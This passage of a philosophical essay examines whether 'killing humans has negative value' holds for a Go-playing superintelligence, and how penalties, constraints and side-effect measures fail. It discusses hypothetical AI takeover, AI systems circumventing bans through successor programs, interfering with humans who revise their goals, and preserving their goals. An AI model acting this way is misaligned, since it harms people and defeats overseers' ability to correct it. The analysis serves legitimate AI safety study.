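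An agent could correctly accept both the disputed sentence and the Go player's reason for planning to kill all humans, because the sentence holds the number of wins fixed and the reason depends on that number changing. Take a player with u = w − 10d, which minds killing a little. With equal wins, killing lowers its utility by 10. If killing adds 20 wins, the player still ends up 10 ahead. Wellman and Doyle point out that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility, because the goal may come with side effects that the agent dislikes. Similarly, doing something the agent dislikes need not lower expected utility.

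### The same zero for a hedonist

So far the strict reading favours Häggström, but it also implies that other agents are neutral about killing, including some who plainly are not.

A hedonist, in the philosophical sense, values only pleasure minus pain. Suppose humans contribute 70 units of net pleasure to the world and animals contribute 30, for a total of 100. If "everything else" includes the total, we must compare our world with one in which every human is dead and the animals are happy enough to reach 100 by themselves. The hedonist is indifferent between the two, so by the calculation used for the Go player, the disputed sentence is false of the hedonist as well. Yet a hedonist who thinks human lives are mostly pleasant would call killing everyone a catastrophe, and Müller has explained "utility" in this hedonistic sense.

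Killing likewise gets a value of zero whenever an agent's utility depends on a single quantity and the clause fixes that quantity. A person who objects to killing because it deprives people of their futures would assign it zero if "everything else" included those futures. Only agents that object to killing itself, apart from everything it causes or takes away, would still assign it a negative value.

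Häggström doesn't apply the clause to hedonism in this way. He rewrites the disputed sentence as the claim that killing all humans reduces the world's net pleasure, "everything else being equal", and he is willing to suppose that this is true. It can be true only if pleasure is free to change. But when he discusses the original sentence, he explicitly fixes the number of Go wins, the only thing the player values.

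Müller and Cannon have the opposite problem. They must let pleasure change, or the sentence is false on their own understanding of utility. But if they let everything an agent values change, the number of Go wins can change too. Once good robots are available, killing then adds 20 wins, and the sentence is false of the Go player for a more alarming reason than before. Both sides need a rule that counts the victims' lost pleasure as part of the killing and the Go wins as part of "everything else", but neither supplies one.

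### What belongs to the killing

The wine drinker faces a small version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preference logic notes that he doesn't prefer a poisoned red to a harmless white. Poison is easy to treat as separate from colour because it can be in either wine, but tannin is harder to separate, since most of it comes from the grape skins that make the wine red.

Von Wright's rule was to fix every basic statement that does not appear in the comparison, which makes the answer depend on vocabulary. "Somebody is still breathing" doesn't mention killing, but it can't be true after the system has killed everybody, so nobody can keep it fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that amplification fails in combination with substitution, the logical rule that lets any statement replace a letter. The breathing example suggests that this happens because amplification treats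 r as independent of whatever the agent is comparing, and many real statements are not.

Another natural way to draw the line is by causes. The *total effect* of killing is the change in utility once all its consequences have arrived. This is usually the relevant number when someone is deciding what to do. The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan insists in *Shelly Kagan on Considering the Full Result* (1998), an extract from his book *Normative Ethics*, that side effects and long-term results count just as much as immediate ones. But if the disputed sentence is about the total effect, "everything else being equal" only requires both outcomes to start from the same situation. The sentence then becomes a forecast, which for the Go player is +20 or −60. The hedonist has to forecast too. If animals did better without people, and their 30 units rose to 50, the total effect would be 50 − 100 = −50.

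The *direct effect* is the change in utility from the killing while all its other consequences stay as they were. This seems to be what the clause is meant to isolate, and it is zero for the Go player. For the hedonist, it depends on which consequences are held fixed. If these are Go wins and the pleasure of animals, the direct effect is −70. If they also include human pleasure, the direct effect is undefined, because dead people can't go on having 70 units of pleasure. We therefore have to decide which consequences count as part of the killing before we can measure its direct effect.

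A more promising approach is to count an effect as part of the killing if no change to the rest of the world could prevent it. On the ordinary view of death, dead people enjoy nothing whatever else happens, so the loss of the victims' pleasure is part of the killing. Machines could still play any number of Go games in a world without people, so the games belong to "everything else". This rule would justify Häggström's different treatment of the two sentences, although he doesn't state it.

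Before applying the rule, the hedonist has to divide total pleasure into human pleasure, which ends when humans die out, and animal pleasure, which can continue without them. Otherwise total pleasure might seem to belong with the Go games, because sufficiently happy animals could make up for the lost human pleasure. Wellman and Doyle similarly recommend replacing "wearing a raincoat in the rain" with the more basic goal of being dry.

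| What has to match in the two outcomes | Difference for the Go player | Difference for the hedonist |
|---|---|---|
| Only the situation before the killing | +20 or −60 | −50 |
| Everything that killing does not itself consist in | 0 | −70 |
| The number of wins and total pleasure | 0 | 0 |

The rule in the middle row has some odd results. Painless killing is possible, so the agony of dying counts as "everything else", even for a hedonist who considers it one of the worst things about a massacre. The disputed sentence can also be true of a Go player that has no moral concern. If its goal is to beat *human* players, as the thought about bribing a human opponent may suggest, killing everyone ends its wins by definition. The player would then have a reason to keep people alive, but only as opponents, and in any conditions that still let them play.

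Doyle and Wellman let the meaning of "equal" vary with the context, so they don't need to find one correct rule. This is probably how people talk. The wine drinker and his waiter, for example, understand each other without a theory of how tannin works. But it doesn't help when two parties have tacitly chosen different contexts, which is roughly what has happened here.

### Ross, Moore and Kagan

Müller and Cannon may not have been thinking of preference logic, since moral philosophers have their own uses for the clause. Their list also includes the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal. Promises are a standard example in the work of W. D. Ross, whose 1930 book *The Right and the Good* introduced the *prima facie duty*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this the most innovative part of his theory.

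According to the definition quoted in *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, an act is a prima facie duty if, because of the kind of act it is, it would be a duty proper were it not also an act of some other kind that matters morally. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross observes that people who keep a promise usually do so because they promised, without calculating the results. He adds that in exceptional cases, keeping a promise would be so disastrous for others that breaking it is right.

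On this model, the disputed sentence means that the killing of all humans counts against any act that involves it, even if something else counts more strongly in favour. Philosophers now usually call such a consideration a *pro tanto reason*. It still has force when outweighed. Someone who rightly breaks a promise, for example, still has to make it up to the other person. A utility function does not represent this remaining force. When the player with u = w − 10d gains its 20 games and loses 10 units, the result is just a net gain of 10.

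Ross's reading makes good sense of the clause, but it changes the subject from what the system prefers to what it has reason to do. Ross did not think that a duty depends on wanting to fulfil it. On his view, u = w would describe an agent indifferent to a reason it has, and whether such reasons exist is a question for metaethics.

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher and contemporary of Ross, set everything else aside more drastically. The course handout *Intrinsic value* (2026) explains that he asked what value a thing would have if it existed absolutely alone. Moore used this test in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, and concluded that the most valuable things by far are certain states of consciousness, above all the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects.

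The killing of all humans can't exist alone, since it needs people to kill, but we can imagine a universe that contains only human lives and compare it with an empty one. The populated universe includes people's affections and pleasures, because these are part of their lives, but not Go tournaments between distant machines. So Moore's test includes and excludes much the same things as the question of what killing consists in. Moore considers the populated universe far better, while the Go player values both equally, provided that nobody in the populated one is playing Go on its behalf.

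Moore warned that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Even if a thing has a definite value in isolation, adding it to a situation may therefore change the value of the whole by some other amount. Kagan (1988) made a related point in *The additive fallacy*, arguing that a common style of moral argument assumes without justification that a factor must make the same difference everywhere. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives an example of such an argument from James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by until he is dead. Neither man seems worse than the other, and Rachels inferred that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in other cases either, such as euthanasia.

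Brown's clearest example of a factor whose effect depends on what else is held fixed is happiness. On a view inspired by Kant, happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. Someone who considered only virtuous people would wrongly conclude that happiness always makes things better.

Kagan's objection applies to the zero-difference calculation, which also changes one factor and fixes the rest. The calculation is reliable for the Go player because its whole utility function is known to be u = w, which doesn't include d. It would be unreliable for an agent whose utility function nobody has written down, since such an agent might be indifferent to killing when it had 100 wins but still care when it had none.

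For the hedonist, even the sign of killing's value can depend on the context. Let h be the net pleasure in human lives. If animals' pleasure is held fixed, killing everyone changes the total by −h. At h = 70, this is the catastrophe described above. But if people would otherwise live in agony, with h at −70, killing them raises the total by 70. So the disputed sentence is true of the hedonist only when human lives contain more pleasure than pain.

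Brown thinks Kagan's opponents made a mistake in arithmetic. If the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y, then "X and X" would be worth twice as much as X. But "X and X" is just X, so X would be worth nothing, and so would everything else. The mistake is counting twice what X and Y have in common. Once Brown corrects for the overlap, adding up the parts places almost no restriction on how anyone ranks complete situations, and even the Kantian view is compatible with adding values this way.

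Brown adds that statements like "all humans are dead" are *incomplete*. They can't be the whole truth about a world, just as nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red. Agents choose between complete situations, so no choice depends on a value attached to the incomplete statement alone. If Brown is right, an agent needs to know only the difference killing makes between complete outcomes, which may vary with context, and not what killing is worth in isolation. This suits utility functions, because their zero point is arbitrary but their ordering of outcomes is not.

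### The exact condition

The definition taken from van Benthem and colleagues did not specify Γ. The sentence also does not specify which situations it covers, and the hedonist's case shows that this matters. Wellman and Doyle allow the situations to be limited, since a condition can be a goal relative to only some of the possible outcomes.

Let r stand for everything in an outcome that the killing does not itself consist in, such as Go wins and the pleasure of animals. Let C be the set of outcomes that the speaker means to cover. The disputed sentence is true of an agent with utility function u if and only if

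u(x) < u(y) for all x and y in C such that d = 1 in x, d = 0 in y, and r is the same in both,

where C contains at least one such pair. The function u = w fails for every choice of C, because the difference is always zero. The hedonist's function passes if C contains only outcomes in which the people who are alive have more pleasure than pain. A function of the form u = w − cd passes for every C that contains a matching pair, so long as c is greater than zero, and it passes however small c is. With c = 0.5, the disputed sentence is true of the Go player, which would still kill everyone to win one more game.

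## Goal specification: how a prohibition on killing is written and when it fails

A weight of 0.5 on killing is plainly too small, so suppose the designers of AlphaGo+++ choose 50 instead. Its utility function is now u = w − 50d, where w again stands for wins and d for the killing. Killing humans has negative value for this system, as it does with any weight above zero, and a system that understands its own goal will believe this. But it will still kill everyone whenever doing so gains it more than 50 wins.

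### The price of a killing

Suppose the system would win 100 games if it left people alone, and that killing them would raise this to 140:

- sparing: 100 − 0 = 100
- killing: 140 − 50 = 90

So it spares them. If killing would raise its wins to 160 instead, the comparison goes the other way:

- sparing: 100 − 0 = 100
- killing: 160 − 50 = 110

The system disliked killing exactly as much in both cases. In the second, it had more to gain.

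If the system isn't sure that robots can replace the people who maintain it, the penalty raises how confident it must be before it kills. Suppose killing everyone leads to 200 wins if robots can do the maintenance and 40 if they can't, with q again the probability that they can. Killing has the higher expected utility when 200q + 40(1 − q) − 50 > 100, which means q > 0.6875. Without the penalty, the condition would be q > 0.375. The system therefore waits until it is about 69 per cent sure of its robots, instead of about 38 per cent.

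The penalty also determines how much risk of accidentally killing everyone the system will accept. An experiment that has a probability p of doing so lowers expected utility by 50p, so the system will accept any risk below 2 per cent for one more win. Suppose it takes a hundred independent risks of 1 per cent, each for one win. Each raises its expected utility, but the chance that humanity survives them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

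A weight of this kind is an exchange rate. *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (McGeachie, 2007), a thesis on how software can represent what people want, gives the example of a traveller who thinks saving an hour on a journey is worth $50 more on the ticket. The traveller dislikes paying but will do so if the flight is quick enough. Under the function u = w − 50d, the human race is likewise worth 50 games of Go.

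The disputed sentence doesn't specify this rate. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) describes several ways for a program to turn "everything else being equal" rules into numbers, and these methods show how much freedom the rules leave. For example, two rules might be that sparing people is better than killing them and that winning is better than losing, with everything else equal in each case. A single game then has four possible outcomes. The rules rank "spare and win" highest and "kill and lose" lowest, but they don't rank "kill and win" against "spare and lose", because those two outcomes differ in both respects.

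One of the methods scores each outcome by the length of the longest chain of successively worse outcomes below it. The best outcome scores 2, the worst scores 0, and the two in the middle score 1 each, so the program would be indifferent between killing everyone to win and sparing everyone and losing. Another method lists the outcomes in any order that obeys the rules, so it can rank either of the middle two above the other. The disputed sentence is true of all the resulting utility functions. Wellman and Doyle had already noted that a set of goals doesn't determine every choice until someone specifies how strongly the agent prefers each goal to its competitors.

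The designers could pick a much larger weight, but to know it was large enough they would need to know how much the system might ever gain. A penalty equal to a million wins might be enough to deter a program that enters tournaments, but it might not deter a system that had covered a continent with computers and could win a million games in an afternoon.

Designers could also cap the value of winning. If wins can never add more than 40 to the system's utility, no number of them will outweigh a certain loss of 50, so deliberately killing everyone would lower its utility. But a system that otherwise expects to win nothing would still accept an almost 80 per cent chance of killing everyone to reach the cap, because 0.8 × 50 is 40.

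### Lexical priority and hard constraints

Some designers might object to setting any exchange rate. They could instead use what philosophers call a *lexical priority*, ranking outcomes the way a dictionary ranks words, by the first letter and then by the second only if the first letters match. The system would compare outcomes by whether it has killed everyone and consider the number of wins only to break ties, so no number of wins could outweigh the killing.

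When the system knows each act's outcome with certainty, a lexical priority may be no different from a large weight. McGeachie and Doyle give an example with four yes-or-no features, each of which takes precedence over all later ones. The sixteen possible outcomes are ranked like the binary numbers from 0 to 15, so weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the ranking exactly. Similarly, if AlphaGo+++ can never win more than 200 games, a weight of 201 on killing will always put sparing people ahead of winning games.

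The two designs behave differently as soon as there is risk. With a weight of 201, the system accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone to win one more game, because the risk lowers its expected utility by only 0.201. A system with a lexical priority rejects that chance if any alternative is even slightly safer.

Winning at Go would almost never influence what such a system does, because two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of human extinction. A match uses electricity, and a power station can have an accident, so playing might carry a 1.1 in a trillion chance of causing extinction, compared with 1.0 in a trillion for sitting idle. The system would then sit idle, even if the match were worth a million wins. Standard expected utility theory excludes such preferences by assumption. Given a good outcome, a middling one and a terrible one, it requires that some small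 enough chance of the terrible outcome be worth accepting to replace the middling one with the good one.

The definition of d determines what the system does instead of playing Go. If d counts only killings the system itself commits, switching itself off may look like the safest choice. If d counts human extinction from any cause, the system has a reason to seize every missile and virus laboratory and stop people from building more, because reducing the risk by even a trillionth takes precedence over everything else it or anyone might want.

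The designers could tell the system to ignore very small probabilities, such as any below one in a billion. But if it took a billion separate risks, each with a 0.9 in a billion chance of killing everyone, it would ignore each one and still have about a 59 per cent chance of killing everyone. It could avoid this by treating the whole series as one act, but it would need a rule for deciding which acts belong together.

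A *hard constraint* removes certain actions from the list of options before the system compares the rest. Suppose AlphaGo+++ kept its original goal, u = w, but was banned from any action with more than a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. The disputed sentence would still be false of this system, but the system would not deliberately kill everyone to gain 60 more wins, or any larger number.

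| Design | Certain killing for 60 more wins | A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone for one more win | The disputed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = w − 50d | Kills | Takes the risk | True |
| Lexical priority for sparing | Spares | Refuses if a safer option exists | True |
| u = w, with the ban | Spares | Takes the risk | False |

Whether the claim that killing humans has negative value is true for a system does not determine whether people are safe from it. If Häggström is right that the claim is false for the Go player, a constraint could still protect us. The system could also kill us for the sake of 51 games even if Müller and Cannon are right that it can consider the claim and believe it.

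The ban has its own problems. Small permitted risks add up, just as they did when the system ignored small probabilities. A system that cares only about winning also has a strong incentive to look for permitted acts that have the forbidden result. It might write a second program that lacks the ban, or stop running the machinery that supplies a city with water. A rule broad enough to forbid all such acts will also forbid many harmless ones. The system also has no reason to stop somebody else from killing everyone, as long as the games continue. This is less clearly a defect, since an agent that would do anything to prevent our extinction might be worse to live with.

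### What a goal leaves out

All three designs assume that somebody thought to write down a prohibition on killing. A designer who is thinking about Go may never do so. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

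The designer didn't want the vase broken and never told the robot that vases are worthless. But leaving a feature out of a utility function has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. According to the paper, an objective that covers only one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference" about the others. The robot may then cause major damage for a tiny advantage in its task, because the damage doesn't lower its utility. AlphaGo+++ could likewise harm people without being given a hostile goal, because its utility function, u = w, leaves out every human being.

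The designer can add penalties for breaking the vase, short-circuiting a socket and damaging the walls, but Amodei and his colleagues doubt that anyone could finish the list. They think designers usually mean something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also expect unplanned changes to do more harm than good on average, because people have arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers to people who write contracts, since both have to translate what they want into terms that are never complete.

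*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a small omission from a robot's goal does unlimited harm. In the paper's model, people care about L features of the world and are better off with more of each. They build a robot whose goal, the *proxy*, mentions only J of these features, where J is smaller than L. The robot keeps changing the world until it has raised the proxy as far as it can.

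Resources are limited, so once the robot has used them all, more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible level. The first theorem is that if the robot's changes eventually settle into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest level in that state. If a missing feature were above its lowest level, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that is in the proxy. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state wouldn't be final.

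The paper applies the model to a website that recommends videos or articles. Its designer cares about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four numbers can't total more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because measuring diversity is costly and measuring well-being is extremely hard.

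Suppose the website starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and that none of them can fall below zero. The recommender then moves attention evenly from the second pair to the first:

| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | What the designer cares about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
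| End | 7.1, 7.1 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the process, the proxy is an excellent guide to what the designer wants. After that, the same behaviour starts to do harm and eventually leaves the designer worse off than before the process began.

The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm, which is that, for any level of well-being, the achievable states at least that good form a *compact* set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns help to produce this condition, because each further unit of revenue then does people less good relative to the resources it uses. When the condition holds, any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually push people below any level of well-being, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The theorem also establishes the converse,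 that unlimited harm is not guaranteed when the condition fails.

The first theorem applies to human lives because people take up land, energy and materials that could go into computers for playing Go. If the goal includes only wins, and the system fully optimizes it, the number of survivors falls to its minimum. Adding survival to the goal protects only survival. The system would keep us alive in whatever way left the most resources for Go, and our freedom, health and companionship would be the next to fall to their minimum. A prohibition on killing is therefore a poor substitute for a goal that includes what people live for.

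These results depend on their assumptions. A system that wins its tournament and stops may never reach the harmful half of the process, and some things people value don't use up anything a machine wants. The theorems also assume that nobody changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell separately consider a human who can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot may waste resources as well as redirect them, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once, which benefits no one. If it wastes nothing and works slowly enough for people to keep up, they can guarantee some improvement by always basing the proxy on the features they currently care about most, provided the robot doesn't interfere. A system that expects to lose games when someone changes its goal has a reason to interfere.

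### Writing "everything else being equal" into the goal

Another remedy in the same paper is to make the robot leave every unmentioned feature unchanged. Then, if the proxy values the mentioned features as people do, any gain in the proxy is a gain for people. This in effect turns "everything else being equal" from part of a comparison into an instruction. The system must win at Go *and keep everything else equal*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large set of features that nobody has listed.

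Researchers have tried to approximate the instruction by penalizing change in general. The robot's score is its reward for the task minus some multiple of the distance between the actual world and a *baseline*, the world it would ideally have left behind. Designers don't have to list every object to protect, such as a vase, but they still have to choose the baseline, and obvious choices can go wrong.

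Take the robot with the box again. Moving the box earns 10 points, a detour around the vase costs 1, and each unwanted change costs 3. A visitor in the room is about to drink a cup of tea. Suppose first that the baseline is the room as it was at the start, when the vase was whole and the cup was full:

- straight through the vase: 10 − 3 (vase) − 3 (empty cup) = 4
- around the vase: 10 − 1 − 3 (empty cup) = 6
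- around the vase, and taking the tea away from the visitor at a cost of 1: 10 − 1 − 1 = 8

The robot avoids breaking the vase, but it also takes away the tea. Amodei and colleagues predicted this kind of behaviour. An agent with this baseline will resist change from any source, including natural processes and people's actions. A very capable one might stop people from building houses or having children.

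Now let the baseline be the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The visitor would have drunk the tea anyway, so an empty cup is no longer a change:

- straight through the vase: 10 − 3 = 7
- around the vase: 10 − 1 = 9
- around the vase, and taking the tea: 10 − 1 − 1 − 3 (full cup) = 5

The robot goes around the vase and leaves the visitor alone. It would also receive a large penalty for killing the visitor, because the visitor would have lived if the robot had done nothing. This improves on u = w.

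"Doing nothing" isn't always harmless, though. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it on somebody. Amodei and colleagues suggest starting from a course of action known to be safe, even if it does the task badly, and improving on that. Rescues are a related problem. If an epidemic would kill a million people without the system's help, the inaction baseline includes those deaths, and the system is penalized for every life it saves.

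The penalty also depends on how the designers describe the world and measure distance. A spinning fan is constantly changing if the description records the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments that includes a box-pushing puzzle about irreversible side effects, raises the same concern about the methods of its time. The choice of measure matters a great deal for killing. If distance means the amount of matter moved, the penalty for poisoning a person is smaller than the penalty for digging a pond.

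Designers could penalise a robot's *power* to cause harm, so that it never carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, but one existing measure of influence doesn't track how much harm an agent could do. This measure, called *empowerment*, counts how much information an agent's actions could pass on to the future state of the world. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that can press a button to cut off electricity to a million houses. Because the agent can only press it or not, the button counts as one bit of influence, and so would a button that killed everyone on Earth. If someone wrote down all the agent's movements in a notebook, the agent would have far more influence by this measure. The penalty could even encourage the agent to break a vase, because afterwards it no longer has the power to break it. By the same reasoning, it could encourage the agent to kill people.

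Researchers have also proposed that systems learn what to avoid from many different tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Later work introduced two measures of side effects, *relative reachability* and *attainable utility preservation*. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment, described side effects as "a large and unsolved problem" and said both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

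Even a perfect measure would apply only to changes the system can foresee. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that any model of a complicated environment leaves something out. A superintelligence would presumably leave out less than today's machines do. But even with better foresight, a big enough gain in the task will outweigh a penalty on side effects, because the penalty has a finite weight, like the 50 in the Go player's utility function.

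### When sparing people costs almost nothing

A superintelligence could also gain very little from killing everyone, because it could find nearly all the materials and energy it wanted elsewhere in the universe. Even a badly designed system might therefore leave us alone.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, considers an AI that is entirely indifferent to people. He argues that the size of the universe wouldn't protect them, because the AI could harvest both the sun and the living things on Earth. Harvesting living things would be worthwhile as long as they contained more energy than the AI would spend collecting it. If the AI surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze even if nobody wanted its inhabitants dead. People might also build a second superintelligence that could be a serious rival to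 the first.

In 2024 Yudkowsky put a figure on the cost of leaving Earth its sunlight. The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at about 150 billion metres from the sun. Seen from the sun, it covers a fraction of the sky equal to

(6.4 × 10⁶ ÷ (2 × 1.5 × 10¹¹))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A system that had enclosed the sun would have to give up a little under half a billionth of its energy to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Yudkowsky compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not send a stranger $77 unless he wanted to.

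Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drew a different lesson from such small numbers in his reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing us. He thought that climate damage from rapid industrial growth was more likely to kill us than a shell around the sun, and that keeping the planet habitable might delay the AI by about a month. He argued that with so little to gain and so short a delay, even a very slight preference for humans to live or die would decide whether the AI killed us. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they don't believe in.

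Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people. He had said in it that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals.

Soares and Christiano agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests, and the penalty formula shows where. With u = w − cd, the system spares a person if c is greater than the number of wins it would lose by doing so. A very small c is enough if the loss is even smaller. If c is zero, the penalty gives the system no reason to accept any loss, although it may still keep people alive because they are useful or because killing them is risky. Soares and Christiano disagree about how likely an AI is to end up with a c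 above zero that refers to actual people.

Whether a "very small" weight is enough depends on how the system's utility is measured. Suppose the resources of the solar system would let AlphaGo+++ win a trillion games, and leaving the gap for sunlight means winning about 450 fewer. A weight of 50 was enough to protect people when killing them would gain 40 wins, but now it would take a weight of around 500, even though the loss is less than a billionth of the total. If the system's utility depended on the *proportion* of possible games it won, a weight of one billionth would be enough however many games became possible. A system that cares by a small fixed amount therefore becomes more dangerous as its opportunities grow, unlike one that will always give up a small share of what it has.

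*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what would happen to people after AI systems had seized power against their developers' intentions. One reader of the notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it can use as it likes. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much utility as it would gain from eight million stars. It would spare us if that meant giving up only our solar system, but would kill us if it meant giving up a galaxy of more than a hundred billion stars.

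Redwood Research thinks sparing people would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and cost it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping them alive in a shelter while the oceans boiled would be cheaper than preserving the Earth, and storing their minds on computers might be cheaper still. A slight preference for human survival could thus keep people alive in conditions most of them would hate. The notes also list cases in which a slight preference would fail altogether:

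- The AI is so impatient that a month's delay costs it more than a millionth of what it values.
- Several AIs are racing one another, and whichever stops to protect people loses a substantial share.
- The AI never gets round to acting on such a minor concern, as people and organisations often don't.

The race is the same case as the 160 wins. In a war between AI systems, a few days' lead might decide which one gets most of the universe. If so, killing people, or not slowing down for them, would gain the winner an enormous amount. Christiano considered this the most likely way for humanity to die after AI systems had taken over. Weaker systems might also kill a great many people during the takeover because they had no easier way to win.

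Estimates of how these considerations balance out are rough. Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI would slightly prefer to keep people alive, and that this would be enough to protect them from its industrial expansion, at about 70 per cent. After adding other causes of death, it estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction if an AI takes over, with about half of all people dying on average. The reader with the stars would go no higher than 10 to 15 per cent for an AI that cared even a little. Redwood describes its notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and neither set of figures is based on measurements of any AI system. The argument that keeping people alive would take few resources shows that a badly chosen goal does not automatically lead to extinction, but it can't show that c is greater than zero.

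### From a written penalty to a trained system

In the cases so far, designers wrote down a utility function and the system maximised it. In machine learning, developers instead score a system's behaviour during training and adjust the system to raise the score, and the goal it ends up with may differ from the one in the scoring formula. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate source of accidents. Even with the right formula, a system may behave badly because its training data were poor or because it meets conditions that differ from those in training. For example, strategies that a robot learns while cleaning offices might be dangerous on a factory floor.

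The penalty on killing shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose the developers train a Go player with the score w − 50d, but the player never gets an opportunity to kill anyone. Then d is zero in every game, so the score is always w, whether the penalty is 50, zero or a billion. The training therefore couldn't favour a system that considers killing someone as bad as losing 50 games over one that doesn't mind killing at all.

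Developers could add simulated opportunities to kill, or written stories about them, and give low scores to systems that take them. This separates some systems from others. But a system that has learned to avoid killing would receive the same scores as one that has learned to avoid killing only in exercises of this kind, and the two would behave differently only when a real opportunity arose.

The theorems about omitted features don't close this gap. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a robot that pursues its proxy without limit, and they derive what happens to the features the proxy omits. A trained system might pursue its goals less thoroughly, or it might have picked up some concern for people from the human writing in its training data. Christiano appeals to this possibility when he calls preference formation "messy" and says he knows of no concrete example of an intelligent system that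 would reliably not care at all. Soares could answer that the same messiness makes the system unlikely to care about people as they are. A formula for c can't settle that disagreement, because developers would now have to discover c in the finished system.

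## Decision theory: would the system revise its goal after reflection?

A system's weight c may change after training ends. AlphaGo+++ might start with c at zero, think about what it is doing, and give itself a goal that includes human beings. Müller and Cannon's objection depends on a generally intelligent system being able to do something like this. Decision theory, the study of how agents should choose given their goals and beliefs, helps us work out when an agent would have a reason to change its goal.

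### Häggström on the four possibilities

Häggström rejects outright two of Müller and Cannon's four suggestions for saving the orthogonality thesis. He argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since humans can, and that it would act on any revision, since AI researchers take a system's goal to be whatever its actions work towards. A revision that changed none of its actions would therefore not have changed its goal. He takes more seriously the other two suggestions, that the system would not reflect on its goals, or that it would reflect but never revise them.

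Häggström is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals. It would have to think about its instrumental goals all the time, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent, but the same isn't true of final goals. People sometimes find it useful to look at their lives from outside, and they seem to do this more than other animals, so perhaps a superintelligence would do it even more. Häggström admits that this is a wild extrapolation and suspects that the answer depends on how engineers design the system.

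He thinks a superintelligence could change its final goal but would rarely or never do so, except in special situations involving other agents.

### Judging the new goal by the old one

Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers changing its goal to protecting ecosystems. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips it predicts each would lead to. It would make very few if it switched to protecting ecosystems, so it keeps its current goal.

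AlphaGo+++ would consider a penalty on killing in the same way. Its goal is still u = w, its number of wins, and the proposed new goal is w − 50d, which includes the penalty. Suppose killing everyone would raise its wins from 100 to 120:

- keep the old goal, and later kill everyone: 120 wins
- adopt the new goal, and later spare them: 100 wins

The system keeps its old goal because it compares the two goals only by how many games it would win, so the penalty of 50 doesn't count. If killing everyone would instead reduce its wins to 40, it would spare people and win 100 games under either goal. It would then be indifferent to adopting the penalty, since the penalty wouldn't change what it does.

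*Superintelligence* and many later works list goal preservation among the instrumental goals that serve almost any final goal, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists it alongside staying alive. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* adds that the system must be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter its utility function. A less intelligent system might change its goal by accident. If so, greater intelligence makes a bad goal less likely to change, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the moral-reasoning reply.

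Dung also uses this comparison to argue that a superintelligence may have no motive to change its goal. He adds that it might not even want to reflect on the goal. He doubts that people who rethink their lives are a counterexample, since nobody revises the goal of breathing.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

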